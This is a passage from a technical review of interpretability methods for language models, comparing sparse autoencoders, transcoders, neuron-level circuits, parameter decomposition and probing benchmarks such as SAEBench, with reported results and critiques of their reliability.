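The connection strength between two features in adjacent layers is the dot product of the earlier feature's write direction with the later feature's read direction, as in a transcoder circuit. In GPT-2 Small, the share of each feature's total connection strength that went to its five strongest successors was 49.5% for features trained on the computation between layers, 34.5% for the best alternative and 20.6% for ordinary SAEs. In GPT-2 Large, one could follow a feature for praise such as "excellent performance" through four layers. A feature for reported speech split into one for what someone said and another for who said it.

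The authors warn that these scores overlap with what the second phase trains for. A high score can also be misleading. In one of their controls, a direct linear map from one code to the next scored 76.6% on average across the eight models, but it predicted the next layer's readings no better than copying the activation unchanged and preserved the model's output poorly. The scores are also surprisingly high for dictionaries with 16 times as many features as dimensions. In GPT-2 small, a write direction would have a total connection strength of about 350 with 12,288 random read directions of length 1, so five connections with a strength of 1 would make up only 1.4% of it. It is hard to see how interference could be low enough to produce the published scores, so the interventions are better evidence.

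In the main intervention test, Kaneko and colleagues added features associated with positive sentiment or truthful answers to the running model. They adjusted the strength for each method so that every method changed the next-token probabilities by the same KL divergence, then measured the effect on the intended behaviour. Across eight models and two tasks, their method had the largest effect in 15 of 16 cases, and in 12 of them it was significantly better than all seven alternatives. On Gemma 2 2B, for example, it shifted the sentiment score by 0.213, compared with 0.193 for end-to-end SAEs.

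The ablation test removed the one to eight strongest features at a layer and measured how much further the output moved from the original. The table gives averages over the eight models.

| Method | Output KL before ablation | Added KL after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-to-sparse | 0.048 | 0.216 |
| End-to-end SAE | 0.052 | 0.185 |

The pattern had exceptions, since end-to-end SAEs had the larger ablation effect on Pythia-160M and the lower output KL on Pythia-410M. Ablating a strong feature also removes more of the activation, but that does not seem to explain the result. On GPT-2 Large, ablating the strongest features had 1.52 times the effect of ablating other features matched for size, compared with 1.37 times for end-to-end SAEs.

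These results show that the new features have concentrated effects on the unchanged model, but not that each feature is one of the model's variables, because ablating a composed feature also changes the output. The method improves modestly on end-to-end SAEs and trains much faster, taking 12.3 hours on Gemma 2 2B, compared with 50 for end-to-end SAEs and 8.2 for ordinary ones. The sparse target itself helps, since a control with the same starting point and number of training steps, but with the activation as its target instead of the sparse code, had an output KL of 0.068 on GPT-2 Large, against 0.046 for the method.

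### Removing what an earlier layer predicts

The residual stream carries over much of a layer's activation from earlier layers. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) fit a linear map with an offset to predict the activation at one selected layer from that at the previous one, and train the later layer's SAE only on the remainder. To rebuild the later activation, they apply the map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and add the later SAE's output.

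On Pythia-1.4B, these *residualised SAEs* reproduced less of the variation in activations than ordinary SAEs (78 to 86%, against 82 to 90%), but preserved the model's predictions better when each SAE received the original activations. On Gemma 2 9B, with several layers replaced in sequence, they increased the prediction loss by 0.74 to 1.09, roughly half as much as ordinary SAEs. However, residualised SAEs have an advantage at later layers, because their reconstructions there also use the active features of all the earlier dictionaries. On Pythia, ordinary SAEs did better when layers were replaced in sequence and few features were active, and they were usually better at removing a misleading cue from a classifier without damaging the rest.

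### Composed features and passed-along structure

Training on the next layer still leaves an incentive to learn composed features. Suppose an MLP responds separately to "red" and "square", with a different effect for each. A transcoder can learn one "red square" feature that writes both effects, which lowers the L1 penalty, as in an SAE. Although the neurons treat colour and shape separately, the loss compares the transcoder's output only with their combined output.

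A Jacobian penalty can make this worse by favoring composed features. With factored features on both sides of the MLP, a red square has two connections, one from "red" to its effect and one from "square" to its effect, each with a slope of 1. With composed features on both sides, it has a single connection with a slope of 1, so the penalty is half as large. A sparse-to-sparse loss would not discourage composed features either, because "red square" at one layer can perfectly predict "red square" at the next.

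Neighbouring layers also match partly because layers pass information along and the residual stream changes slowly, rather than because of what the layer computes. Kaneko and colleagues found that copying each activation unchanged already explained 32% of the variation in the next layer's readings, compared with 59% for their trained features. Poduval and colleagues argue that dictionaries should represent what a model does and not "what it passively transmits". But a dictionary trained after subtracting the predictable part can miss information that later layers use. If layer 6 writes a variable that layer 18 reads, the dictionary for layer 12 may have no feature for it, although the information is present at layer 12.

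Researchers at Apollo Research, which developed the Local Interaction Basis, have argued that decomposing activations in isolation finds features of the activations, which are not necessarily the features the model uses. They say plain transcoders have the same problem, as do crosscoders, which use one sparse code to reconstruct several layers at once. Both methods train on more than one set of activations, but if two sets of features predict those activations equally well and are equally sparse, the training loss does not favour the set that the model's weights use.

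## Using neurons or weights instead of a learned dictionary

Researchers who learn a dictionary of features then have to check whether the network uses them. They can instead start from the network's neurons and weights, which it certainly uses.

### What the output weights read

If the neurons of an MLP layer have values $h_1, h_2, \dots$, the layer adds

$$m = \sum_i h_i\, w_i$$

to the residual stream, where $w_i$ is a column of the layer's output matrix. The output weights multiply each neuron's value directly. The value of an SAE feature is an encoder's estimate, which can be wrong, but a neuron's value needs no estimate and the sum has no reconstruction error. The neurons' axes are also special because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so the layer would compute something different if its inputs were expressed in rotated axes. Researchers call this a *privileged basis*.

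Most recent language models use gated neurons, which have two read directions:

$$h_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x).$$

The SiLU is a smooth version of the ReLU and stays close to zero for negative inputs, so the first factor works as a gate. The second factor can have either sign, so the neuron can add a positive or negative multiple of $w_i$ to the stream. Because these can mean different things, researchers often label the two signs, or *poles*, separately.

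The output weights read every neuron, but later layers receive only the weighted sum. Each MLP layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons and writes to a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so there are at least 10,240 independent ways to change the neurons' values without changing what the layer writes. The variable that matters to later layers may be a weighted sum of many neurons, as it was for the ten neurons that approximated $x^2$.

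### Why one neuron can cover several concepts

Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons seemed too hard to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay, Nick Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. In the small model that Bricken and colleagues studied, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. An automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could interpret only about 1.7% of a model's neurons, even by its most generous measure.

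Superposition was the usual explanation for neurons that mix concepts, but Bricken and colleagues gave an example in which a neuron does so without it. Suppose that each input contains exactly one of four equally likely features, and a network with a single on-off neuron must predict which one. If the neuron fires only for feature A, the network can identify the feature with certainty a quarter of the time. Otherwise three equally likely candidates remain and the cross-entropy loss is $\ln 3$, so the average loss is $\frac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron fires for both A and B, two candidates always remain and the loss is lower, at $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

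| The neuron fires for | Cross-entropy loss | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| one feature | $\tfrac34 \ln 3 \approx 0.82$ | 0.5 |
| two features | $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ | 0.5 |

Training on cross-entropy, the usual loss for language models, therefore favours the mixed neuron. Training on squared error would favour neither option. The mixed neuron is not an example of superposition, because no later layer can recover A and B separately. Making a network's activations so sparse that superposition is impossible would therefore not guarantee that each neuron has a single meaning.

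How much mixing helps depends on how scarce neurons are. Two mixed neurons can distinguish all four features because each feature gets its own combination of on and off. Two neurons that each detect a single feature cannot tell the other two apart, which gives a loss of $\tfrac12 \ln 2 \approx 0.35$. With three neurons, single-feature detectors do as well as mixed ones. The example does not determine which features share a neuron. In a real network, related features are probably easier to combine because the same inputs help to detect both.

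A concept can also be spread over many neurons. This once seemed hard to square with the neurons' role, because a small change to each neuron produces a nearly linear response, and a linear response computes nothing new. *Some additional SAE thoughts* explains how spreading can still work. Take a feature whose direction has the entry 0.1 for each of 100 neurons with nonlinearity $\varphi$. An input of strength $s$ changes each neuron's input by $0.1s$, and the output along the same direction is

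$$100 \times 0.1 \times \varphi(0.1s) = 10\,\varphi(0.1s).$$

If the input is ten times as strong, the output is $10\,\varphi(s)$, which has the full curve of a single neuron. The input strength has to grow only with the square root of the number of neurons. But stronger inputs interfere more with each other, so fewer such features can be active at once. A network could therefore compute with features that no single neuron represents. Only experiments can show how often trained networks do this.

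### Circuits made of neurons

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared neurons with SAE features on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. After "The parents", for example, the model should prefer "are" to "is". Harder sentences put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, the team ranked units (neurons or SAE features) by their estimated effect on 300 pairs of sentences, then tested the highest-ranked units on 40 other pairs.

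They scored a set of units $C$ by replacing every unit outside it with its average value. If $m$ is the difference between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb, the *faithfulness* of $C$ is

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $M$ is the intact model and $\varnothing$ has every unit replaced. A perfect circuit scores 1. The team also replaced the circuit and kept everything else, which should give a score of 0 if the circuit contains all the units that matter. They call this *completeness*.

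Earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are because they used the coordinates of the layer's output ($m$ in the first formula) instead of the neuron values $h_i$. The output has no privileged basis, and circuits built from its coordinates were about 100 times as large as circuits built from neurons.

The remaining gap came from how the effects were estimated. With integrated gradients, which Fillingham and colleagues also used, neurons were still somewhat less sparse than SAE features. Arora and colleagues then used RelP, which fixes part of each nonlinear operation at its value for the given text. A single backward pass can then divide the output among the units. When a neuron multiplies two factors, RelP gives each factor half the credit. Without the halving, each factor in a product of 2 and 3 would get a credit of 6, for a total of 12 instead of 6.

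With RelP, about 200 neurons (counting a neuron once for each position in the sentence where it matters) gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, closing the gap with SAEs. The whole model has about 459,000 neurons. Neurons also needed considerably smaller circuits than the alternatives when the ranking used single sentences instead of matched pairs.

The result concerns the number of units, and the neurons in a small circuit can still do other things elsewhere. The connections were also much less sparse than the neurons: starting from the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, the team needed about 100,000 connections to exceed 80% faithfulness. A diagram of that size would be too large for anyone to read. The experiment compared ways of scoring connections and did not compare neurons with transcoders, whose main advantage is simple connections.

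A second experiment reproduced a circuit that other researchers had found with cross-layer transcoders. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. In the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with large effects and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups as in the earlier work. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. Every group except the general "state" group could change the model's top answer. For most of 50 such questions, changing one neuron for saying a capital switched the top answer from the capital to the state.

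These interventions are good evidence that some neurons represent recognisable steps of a computation. They are weaker evidence about the other 234 neurons in the Dallas circuit, because a person chose the 23 for their clear descriptions. Arora and colleagues accept that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

### Does a neuron have one job?

Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further and argues that most neurons are understandable without a dictionary. Cammarata estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main function, another 7% have two related functions, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. On this account, many neurons look mixed because they gradually came to respond to more things. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which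 does not contain "iy". A famous neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and car fronts turned out to respond to V shapes.

Cammarata calls the 90% figure preliminary and says it depends on what counts as one thing and on how many weak activations are included. It also isn't directly comparable with the earlier 1.7%, because both the models and the criteria changed. GPT-2 XL, the model in the 2023 project, allows a fairer comparison. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata now finds one main meaning in about 70% of a random sample of 500 GPT-2 XL neurons, though the criterion still differs from the 2023 project's.

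Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Nanda thinks that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely and that several of its examples still look mixed. Hindustan Times reports another concern, that even if people understand some of what a neuron does, it is hard to guarantee that they have seen everything, and a neuron that looks harmless may play a different part in combination with others.

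The dispute over definitions is easier to settle by looking at what a neuron writes instead of what makes it fire. A neuron always adds the same vector, up to its size and sign, so that vector doesn't show later layers which input caused it. Shone and Dunlap (2026) took this approach in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B fires on text about the password cracker John the Ripper and on text about the author of the fourth Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both cases the neuron pushes the model towards the word "John".

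In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Facts were distributed across neurons, so making the model get one wrong usually required changing many of them, but the neurons involved generally represented related concepts.

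This is better evidence about what later layers can read than a list of the texts that activate each neuron, but it does not rule out composed features. A neuron that writes both "red" and "square" would pass a test for unrelated concepts if the judge considered colour and shape related, even if different later neurons read the two parts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also from 2026, Shone and Dunlap found that selected neurons changed models' behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

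### How many neurons a model needs at once

A clear description of each neuron is less useful if thousands of neurons matter on every token. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured how many neurons matter in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. The model is a mixture of experts, in which each layer has many small MLPs and a router chooses a few of them for each token. Removing the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neuron activations raised the prediction loss by only 2.9%.

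Most neurons had either one role or one role that mattered far more than the rest, although Tigges and colleagues say that some are mixed. Given a short description of a neuron, a language model could distinguish passages that activate it from random text with 95% accuracy. Replacing the neuron's strong activations with values predicted from the description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it. The descriptions thus cover strong activations well. But a rare behaviour can fail completely when average loss rises by 2.9%, so the result does not resolve Nanda's concern about completeness.

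The 92.2% figure also leaves out an expert that is always active, which the experiment did not change. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports that the same rule keeps about 18% of the active neurons when that expert is included. The same post measured how many neurons 23 open models need to keep the rise in loss within 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. That number also rose with model size in the three other families of models without experts, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.

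For the largest Gemma 3 model, 286,000 neurons per token is about 4,600 per layer, whereas SAEs typically use tens or a few hundred features. A dictionary therefore gives a much shorter description of each token, but with some error. The comparison slightly favors SAEs, because their reconstructions usually damage the model's predictions more. The verb circuits can use as few as 200 neurons because they only have to preserve the choice between two forms of a verb, rather than nearly everything the model predicts.

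### Splitting the weights into parts

*Parameter decomposition* starts from the weights themselves, without assuming that the neurons are the right units. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top, \qquad Wx = \sum_c u_c\,(v_c \cdot x).$$

Each piece reads the activation along $v_c$ and writes along $u_c$. Any matrix can be split into such pieces in infinitely many ways, so the method looks for a split in which the network needs only a few pieces on each input.

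The cat and happy variables show why this can find the right read directions. Suppose a matrix has the rows (1, −0.75) and (0, 1.25), so it outputs one number for "cat" and one for "happy". We can split this matrix into its two rows, each reading one variable, or into its two columns, each reading one coordinate of the activation. The table gives the number of pieces needed to keep the output exact.

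| Text | Activation | Split into rows | Split into columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat, not happy | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| happy, no cat | (0.6, 0.8) | 1 | 2 |
| happy cat | (1.6, 0.8) | 2 | 2 |

The split into rows needs fewer pieces, and its read directions are the ones that the matrix uses for the two variables.

An early version, *attribution-based* parameter decomposition, uses gradients to estimate which pieces matter for an input, and trains the pieces so that the network gives the same output with only those. Each piece can extend across the whole network, so the method takes a lot of compute. *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq et al., published by Goodfire in June 2025) describes a *stochastic* version that uses pieces of the simple form above, one matrix at a time. A small auxiliary network predicts each piece's importance for each input, a number $g_c$ from 0 to 1. Training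 then multiplies each piece by a random number between $g_c$ and 1, and penalises both changes in the network's output and high importance values. If a piece has an importance of 0, the output has to stay the same whether the piece is present, absent or scaled to anything in between.

This requirement can rule out composed features. Suppose the matrix above had a piece for "happy cat" that was unimportant for the other two texts. It would have to contribute nothing for (1, 0) or (0.6, 0.8). Because the piece is linear, it would also contribute nothing for their sum, (1.6, 0.8), which represents the happy cat. An SAE can have a "happy cat" feature because its loss doesn't tie the feature to the matrix that reads the activation. The argument holds exactly only when the rest of the network responds to every change in the matrix's output. If a later nonlinearity discards some of these changes,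 composed pieces become possible again.

Parameter decomposition also suits the model whose circuits read either animals or their attributes, because each circuit's weights can have their own pieces.

The main weakness is that neither version was shown to work on a full language model. Both were developed on small artificial networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. Success with known mechanisms is a necessary check, but SAEs with better encoders also did well on this kind of test, and their advantage then shrank or reversed on Pythia. The stochastic version also brings back something like an encoder, because it uses an auxiliary network to predict importance. If that network wrongly marks a piece as unimportant, the output changes and training penalises the mistake, but only on training inputs. A mechanism that spans several matrices also comes out as separate pieces, which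 someone has to group afterwards.

### The residual stream has no neurons

Neurons exist only inside MLP layers. The residual stream has no nonlinearity that acts on each coordinate separately. Rotating the stream and applying the opposite rotation in every matrix that reads it leaves the model's function unchanged, once the fixed scaling factors of the normalisation steps are absorbed into those matrices. There is therefore no architectural reason to expect the stream's individual coordinates to be more meaningful than any other directions.

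One can still describe the stream by what the neurons write into it, using the same dot products as in transcoder circuits but without a dictionary's error. However, thousands of neurons may contribute to one reading, even if none of them represents the variable being read. A list of neurons also leaves out what the token embeddings and attention layers write to the stream. In the verb experiments, the attention layers kept running normally while Arora and colleagues replaced neurons, so the 200 neurons do not explain how information about whether the subject is singular or plural reaches the verb's position.

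Parameter decomposition can in principle cover attention, which also consists of weight matrices. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, said he expects researchers to use different tools for different parts of a model. He suggested parameter decomposition for attention and, for the residual stream, a method that finds meaningful subspaces. He thought MLPs would need few extra tools because they are already fairly sparse.

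That division fits the evidence so far. For a behaviour that depends mainly on MLP layers, it makes sense to try neurons before training a dictionary, because neurons need no training and a dictionary that takes as many units to explain the behaviour adds little. But getting a short list of what a single residual stream activation contains still requires a dictionary or a set of probes, because neurons and weight pieces describe how the model reads and writes the stream and don't give a sparse code for the activation itself.

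## Testing with probes and control dictionaries

The tests of a dictionary that take the least compute don't intervene on the model. They record activations once, encode them, and check whether a known concept shows up in a few entries of the code. This measures how concentrated the concept is in the code, but not what the later layers do. These tests also need controls, because a dictionary with tens of thousands of features will match some concepts by chance.

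### How to probe a code

*Sparse probing* trains a classifier that may use only $k$ learned features. The most thorough version comes from Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, who applied it to 113 yes-or-no tasks. One of them is to tell whether a text contains the phrase "living room". They ran the model on labelled texts and encoded the activation at the last token. If $T_1$ and $T_0$ are the training texts with and without the phrase, the next step is to pick the $k$ features with the largest difference in average value,

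$$\left|\frac{1}{|T_1|}\sum_{x \in T_1} f_i(x) - \frac{1}{|T_0|}\sum_{x \in T_0} f_i(x)\right| ,$$

and fit a logistic regression to those features alone. A second classifier gets the whole raw activation. Both are then scored on held-out texts, and again on texts that differ from the training data in a way that should not matter, such as being in French. The score is the AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.

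In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) point out a weakness in the selection step. A feature with large values can differ greatly in average value between the classes and still separate them badly. Rescaling the features before selection helps when $k$ is below about 32.

With a ReLU encoder, a one-feature classifier compares a dot product with a threshold, as a linear probe on the raw activation does, so it can be more accurate than the best possible linear probe only by luck. It is most likely to outperform a trained probe when labels are scarce or wrong, because the dictionary learned the feature's read direction without labels.

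Passing a probing test shows that the encoder can pick out the concept and that the dictionary has not scattered it over many features. It doesn't show that any later neuron reads along the same direction. Probing also doesn't test the write directions, which are the decoder's columns. Shuffling those columns would leave every probing score the same but make the reconstructions useless to later layers.

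Failing to find a feature is equally limited evidence, because the information may still be easy to read from the activation. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted one kind of error from the activation with an AUC of 0.925, but no single SAE feature passed the tests for it.

### Do learned features make better probes?

Kantamneni and colleagues asked whether a dictionary helps someone who already has good probing methods. If they had trained many SAE probes and reported the best test score, some would have won by chance. So they picked the method that did best on validation data, as a practitioner would, and reported its test score. They compared the results with and without SAE probes among the options. The other options were five standard classifiers on raw activations, ranging from logistic regression to small neural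 networks.

On Gemma 2 9B, with up to 1,024 training examples, this procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average test score fell slightly. On average, SAEs also gave no meaningful improvement in any of the three settings where they seemed more likely to help: few examples, very unequal classes and partly wrong labels.

They also did worse than logistic regression on most of eight tasks with shifted test data. One feature, described as "mentions of living rooms", had an AUC of 0.99 on English texts and 0.64 on French ones, and it did not activate on the French phrase. Removing features whose descriptions looked irrelevant raised the score on the shifted data by only 0.024 for this task, so irrelevant features were not the main problem. The living-room feature's description was too broad, because the feature detects an English phrase. These results do not show whether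 Gemma's later layers use a variable that covers both languages.

The choice of baseline matters a great deal. An earlier study at Anthropic had found a small advantage for SAE probes that pool features over all the tokens in a text. Kantamneni and colleagues got a similar impression at first:

| SAE probe | Raw-activation baseline | Tasks on which the SAE probe wins |
|---|---|---|
| last token | last token | 2.2% |
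| pooled over tokens | last token | 19.6% |
| better of the two | better of last token and attention-weighted pooling | 8.7% |

Most of the apparent gain came from letting only one side see the whole text.

Newer results haven't changed this conclusion much. Barin-Pacela and colleagues slightly outperformed raw activations, but only with iterative inference. Tyagi and Heimersheim found that, with very few positive examples, a wider SAE with fewer active features made a worse spam probe than a narrower one. With one to ten positive examples, adding many negative ones raised the AUC of their best probes by 0.045 on emails but by only 0.012 on text messages, which the probes had not been trained on.

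The readable features helped people notice faults in the data. One feature separated human from AI-written text with an AUC of 0.82, but it mostly responded to punctuation, and the AI texts in that dataset more often ended with a full stop. This is a good reason to check where a successful feature activates before naming it. Another feature, for ungrammatical text, conflicted with many labels in a well-known grammar dataset, and those labels were often wrong. On the mislabelled examples, it outperformed the logistic regression, which had been trained on the bad labels. Kantamneni and colleagues could also find both faults with ordinary probes once they knew to look for them.

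### What SAEBench measures

Probing is one of eight measures in the standard test suite for SAEs, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, applied to more than 200 dictionaries of seven designs. The measures differ in what reads the features:

| Measure | What it tests | What reads the features |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | whether reconstructions preserve predictions | the model |
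| Automated interpretability | whether a description predicts when a feature activates | another language model |
| Sparse probing | whether a few features capture a concept | a new classifier |
| Absorption | whether general features miss special cases | a probe for first letters |
| Spurious correlation removal (SCR) | whether ablating a few features removes a misleading cue | a new classifier |
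| Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) | whether ablating one class's features harms only that class | several new classifiers |
| RAVEL | whether one attribute can change without the others | the model |
| Unlearning | whether suppressing features removes only chosen knowledge | the model |

Only three of the eight metrics involve the model's own later layers. SCR and TPP are not among them, because they ablate features in stored activations and observe the effect on a classifier.

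The measures rank dictionaries differently. At low L0, BatchTopK dictionaries, which fix the number of active features per batch instead of per token, recovered the most loss. Matryoshka dictionaries, in which smaller groups of features must also reconstruct the activation by themselves, recovered less but scored best on absorption, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and RAVEL. Plain ReLU dictionaries recovered the least loss, but wide ones with an L0 above 200 were the best at one-feature probing. Wider dictionaries usually recovered more loss and scored better on automated interpretability, but did worse on absorption and SCR. Wider Matryoshka dictionaries, however, generally did better on SCR and only slightly worse on absorption.

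Probing only weakly distinguished the designs. Every SAE clearly beat a classifier that scored 0.65 using the same number of raw residual-stream coordinates, but this baseline is easy to beat because those coordinates have no special meaning. The baseline used by Kantamneni and colleagues, a probe on the full activation, is much harder to beat.

### How far to trust the scores

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited five measures from the table and a version of sparse probing that uses the 113 datasets. As one check, Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds. For one-feature probing on SAEBench's original five datasets, two single scores had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, compared with 0.004 on the 113 datasets.

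Another check used artificial activations made from 16,384 known features. Across 35 SAEs, one-feature probing had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how well the write directions matched the true ones. This is reassuring because a probe never uses the write directions, but the correlation exists only because training fits the encoder and decoder together. Probing with 16 features saturated, with accuracy above 0.99 for almost every SAE, even though the average match to the true directions ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

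SCR and TPP did badly. With ten features ablated, a perfect dictionary had a lower SCR score than 11 of the 35 trained ones, and TPP scores were unrelated to the quality of the directions. With 500 ablated, both scores fell as real SAEs trained for longer. Chanin recommends dropping both measures, which seems right. Two of the five Matryoshka wins then count for much less, and sparse probing was also poor at telling dictionaries apart. The wins on absorption and RAVEL are better evidence, although Chanin did not audit absorption. Even the better measures need several training runs to distinguish similar dictionaries. When Chanin compared four Matryoshka variants with three seeds each, the best variant on several common measures was different for every seed.

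### Supervised reference dictionaries

A dictionary's scores are easier to interpret when compared with those of a dictionary known to work. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) built such a dictionary for the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, where a sentence names Mary once and John twice and the model has to continue it with "Mary". Earlier work had traced the attention heads involved and found that three attributes matter: the indirect object (Mary), the repeated subject (John), and which name comes first.

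The reference dictionary has one vector for each value of each attribute. For "the indirect object is Mary", the vector is the average activation over prompts with that property minus the average over all prompts:

$$u_{\text{IO}=\text{Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{IO} = \text{Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a].$$

The reconstruction $\hat a$ is the overall average plus the three vectors that apply to the prompt. Each feature is either on or off. Nothing here comes from optimisation. With enough data, the vectors for an attribute that isn't linearly detectable shrink to zero.

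Makelov and colleagues tested the dictionary on groups of attention heads, using the difference between the model's scores for the two names, which averages about 3.3. For *sufficiency*, they replaced the activations with the reconstructions and checked how much of this difference survived. For *necessity*, they removed what the dictionary explains, leaving the overall average plus the reconstruction error $a - \hat a$. If the dictionary contains everything relevant, this should hurt as much as replacing the activation with the average alone. Writing $m$ for the average score difference, the necessity score is

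$$1 - \frac{|m_{\text{average + error}} - m_{\text{average}}|}{|m_{\text{intact}} - m_{\text{average}}|}.$$

For example, if the score difference is 3.3 in the intact model, 0.3 with the average alone and 0.9 with the error added back, then adding the error back restores a fifth of the effect, and necessity is 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8.

The *control* test edits one attribute, for example changing Mary to Anna by subtracting Mary's vector and adding Anna's. The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same next token as it does with the real activation from a prompt with Anna. Probes for all three attributes can also check the edit without using the model's predictions. The probe for the indirect object should now output Anna, and the outputs of the other two should stay the same.

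An SAE has no labelled feature for Mary, so Makelov and colleagues searched for the features whose removal or addition brings the activation closest to the target. They allowed two changes, normally removing one feature and adding another, as in the supervised edit. But if a dictionary had one composed feature for every combination of names and order, about 100,000 features, swapping a single feature could make any edit even though the dictionary doesn't separate the attributes. They therefore also measured how much of the reconstruction the removed features had accounted for.

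SAEs trained on activations from this task did well on sufficiency and necessity, while those trained on general web text did not. On control, plain ReLU SAEs were clearly worse than the reference, but gated and especially TopK SAEs came close to it. They came closer when the search could use any active feature than when it had to choose features by how well they matched the attribute's meaning. An SAE with random, frozen write directions did much worse, so the learned directions mattered. The preprint of *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) had concluded that SAEs controlled the model less successfully than supervised features, but the published version reversed this conclusion for the newer designs.

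That success came under favorable conditions, since the best SAEs were trained only on this task and were limited to three active features, the same as the number of attributes. The method also requires finding the right attributes first, and a concept that is natural to people may not be one the model uses in its computation. When earlier circuit work has identified the attributes, however, the reference is much better than a probe, because editing its vectors changes what the unchanged model predicts.

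### Dictionaries for untrained models

A score that reflects what a model has learned should be lower for a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025, revised January 2026). They scored 100 features from each SAE by how accurately a language model's descriptions predicted which tokens would activate them.

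In the largest model, the accuracy curves for trained and random weights overlapped. The gap between them was larger in the smaller models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one. Accuracy was close to chance in a control where every token got fresh random noise instead of its usual embedding.

The reply is that a random network still preserves the structure of its input. Suppose the token embeddings are sparse sums of directions, $x = Dz$. A layer that multiplies them by a random matrix $W$ gives

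$$Wx = (WD)\,z ,$$

which has the same sparse code $z$ with different write directions. An SAE that finds "the token is *the*" in such a network has described the activations correctly. Heap and colleagues accept this, and their small experiments suggest that random layers with a nonlinearity may even make activations sparser. But a random network has no trained later layers for the feature to serve, so a good description alone is no evidence that a model uses the feature.

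The features did differ between trained and random models, although the average score doesn't reflect this. In trained models, they activated on a wider variety of tokens in later layers, while in random models they stayed tied to one or a few. Farnik and colleagues' Jacobians also pass this control, since they were much sparser in trained models than in random ones.

### Dictionaries with random parts

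A different control keeps the trained model and restricts the dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports these scores for trained SAEs and for restricted versions:

| Measure | Trained SAE | Restricted SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Automated interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| One-feature probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| RAVEL | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The probing gap of 0.03 is smaller than the 0.035 that Chanin considers reliable when comparing two single scores. The paper suggests that the dictionary's size alone can inflate its probing score, since some of its 73,728 features will match a concept by chance.

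The close results for interpretability and RAVEL come from a mild restriction that keeps each write direction at a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start. This still leaves a lot of room to learn, because a unit vector with a component of 0.8 along its start can have a component of 0.6 along any perpendicular direction. A write direction that starts out perpendicular to a model feature can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 to it.

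Trained SAEs more clearly outperform a stricter control, SAEs with completely frozen write directions. The trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74 on RAVEL, compared with 0.57 to 0.62 for the frozen version. On one-feature probing, the frozen version still matched the trained SAE in one setting, at 0.70, as one might expect because the test ignores the write directions. Freezing the read directions instead lowered that score to 0.65, about what SAEBench found for raw coordinates. A new dictionary should therefore beat one with frozen read directions on probing and one with frozen write directions on interventions.

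### Agreement between seeds

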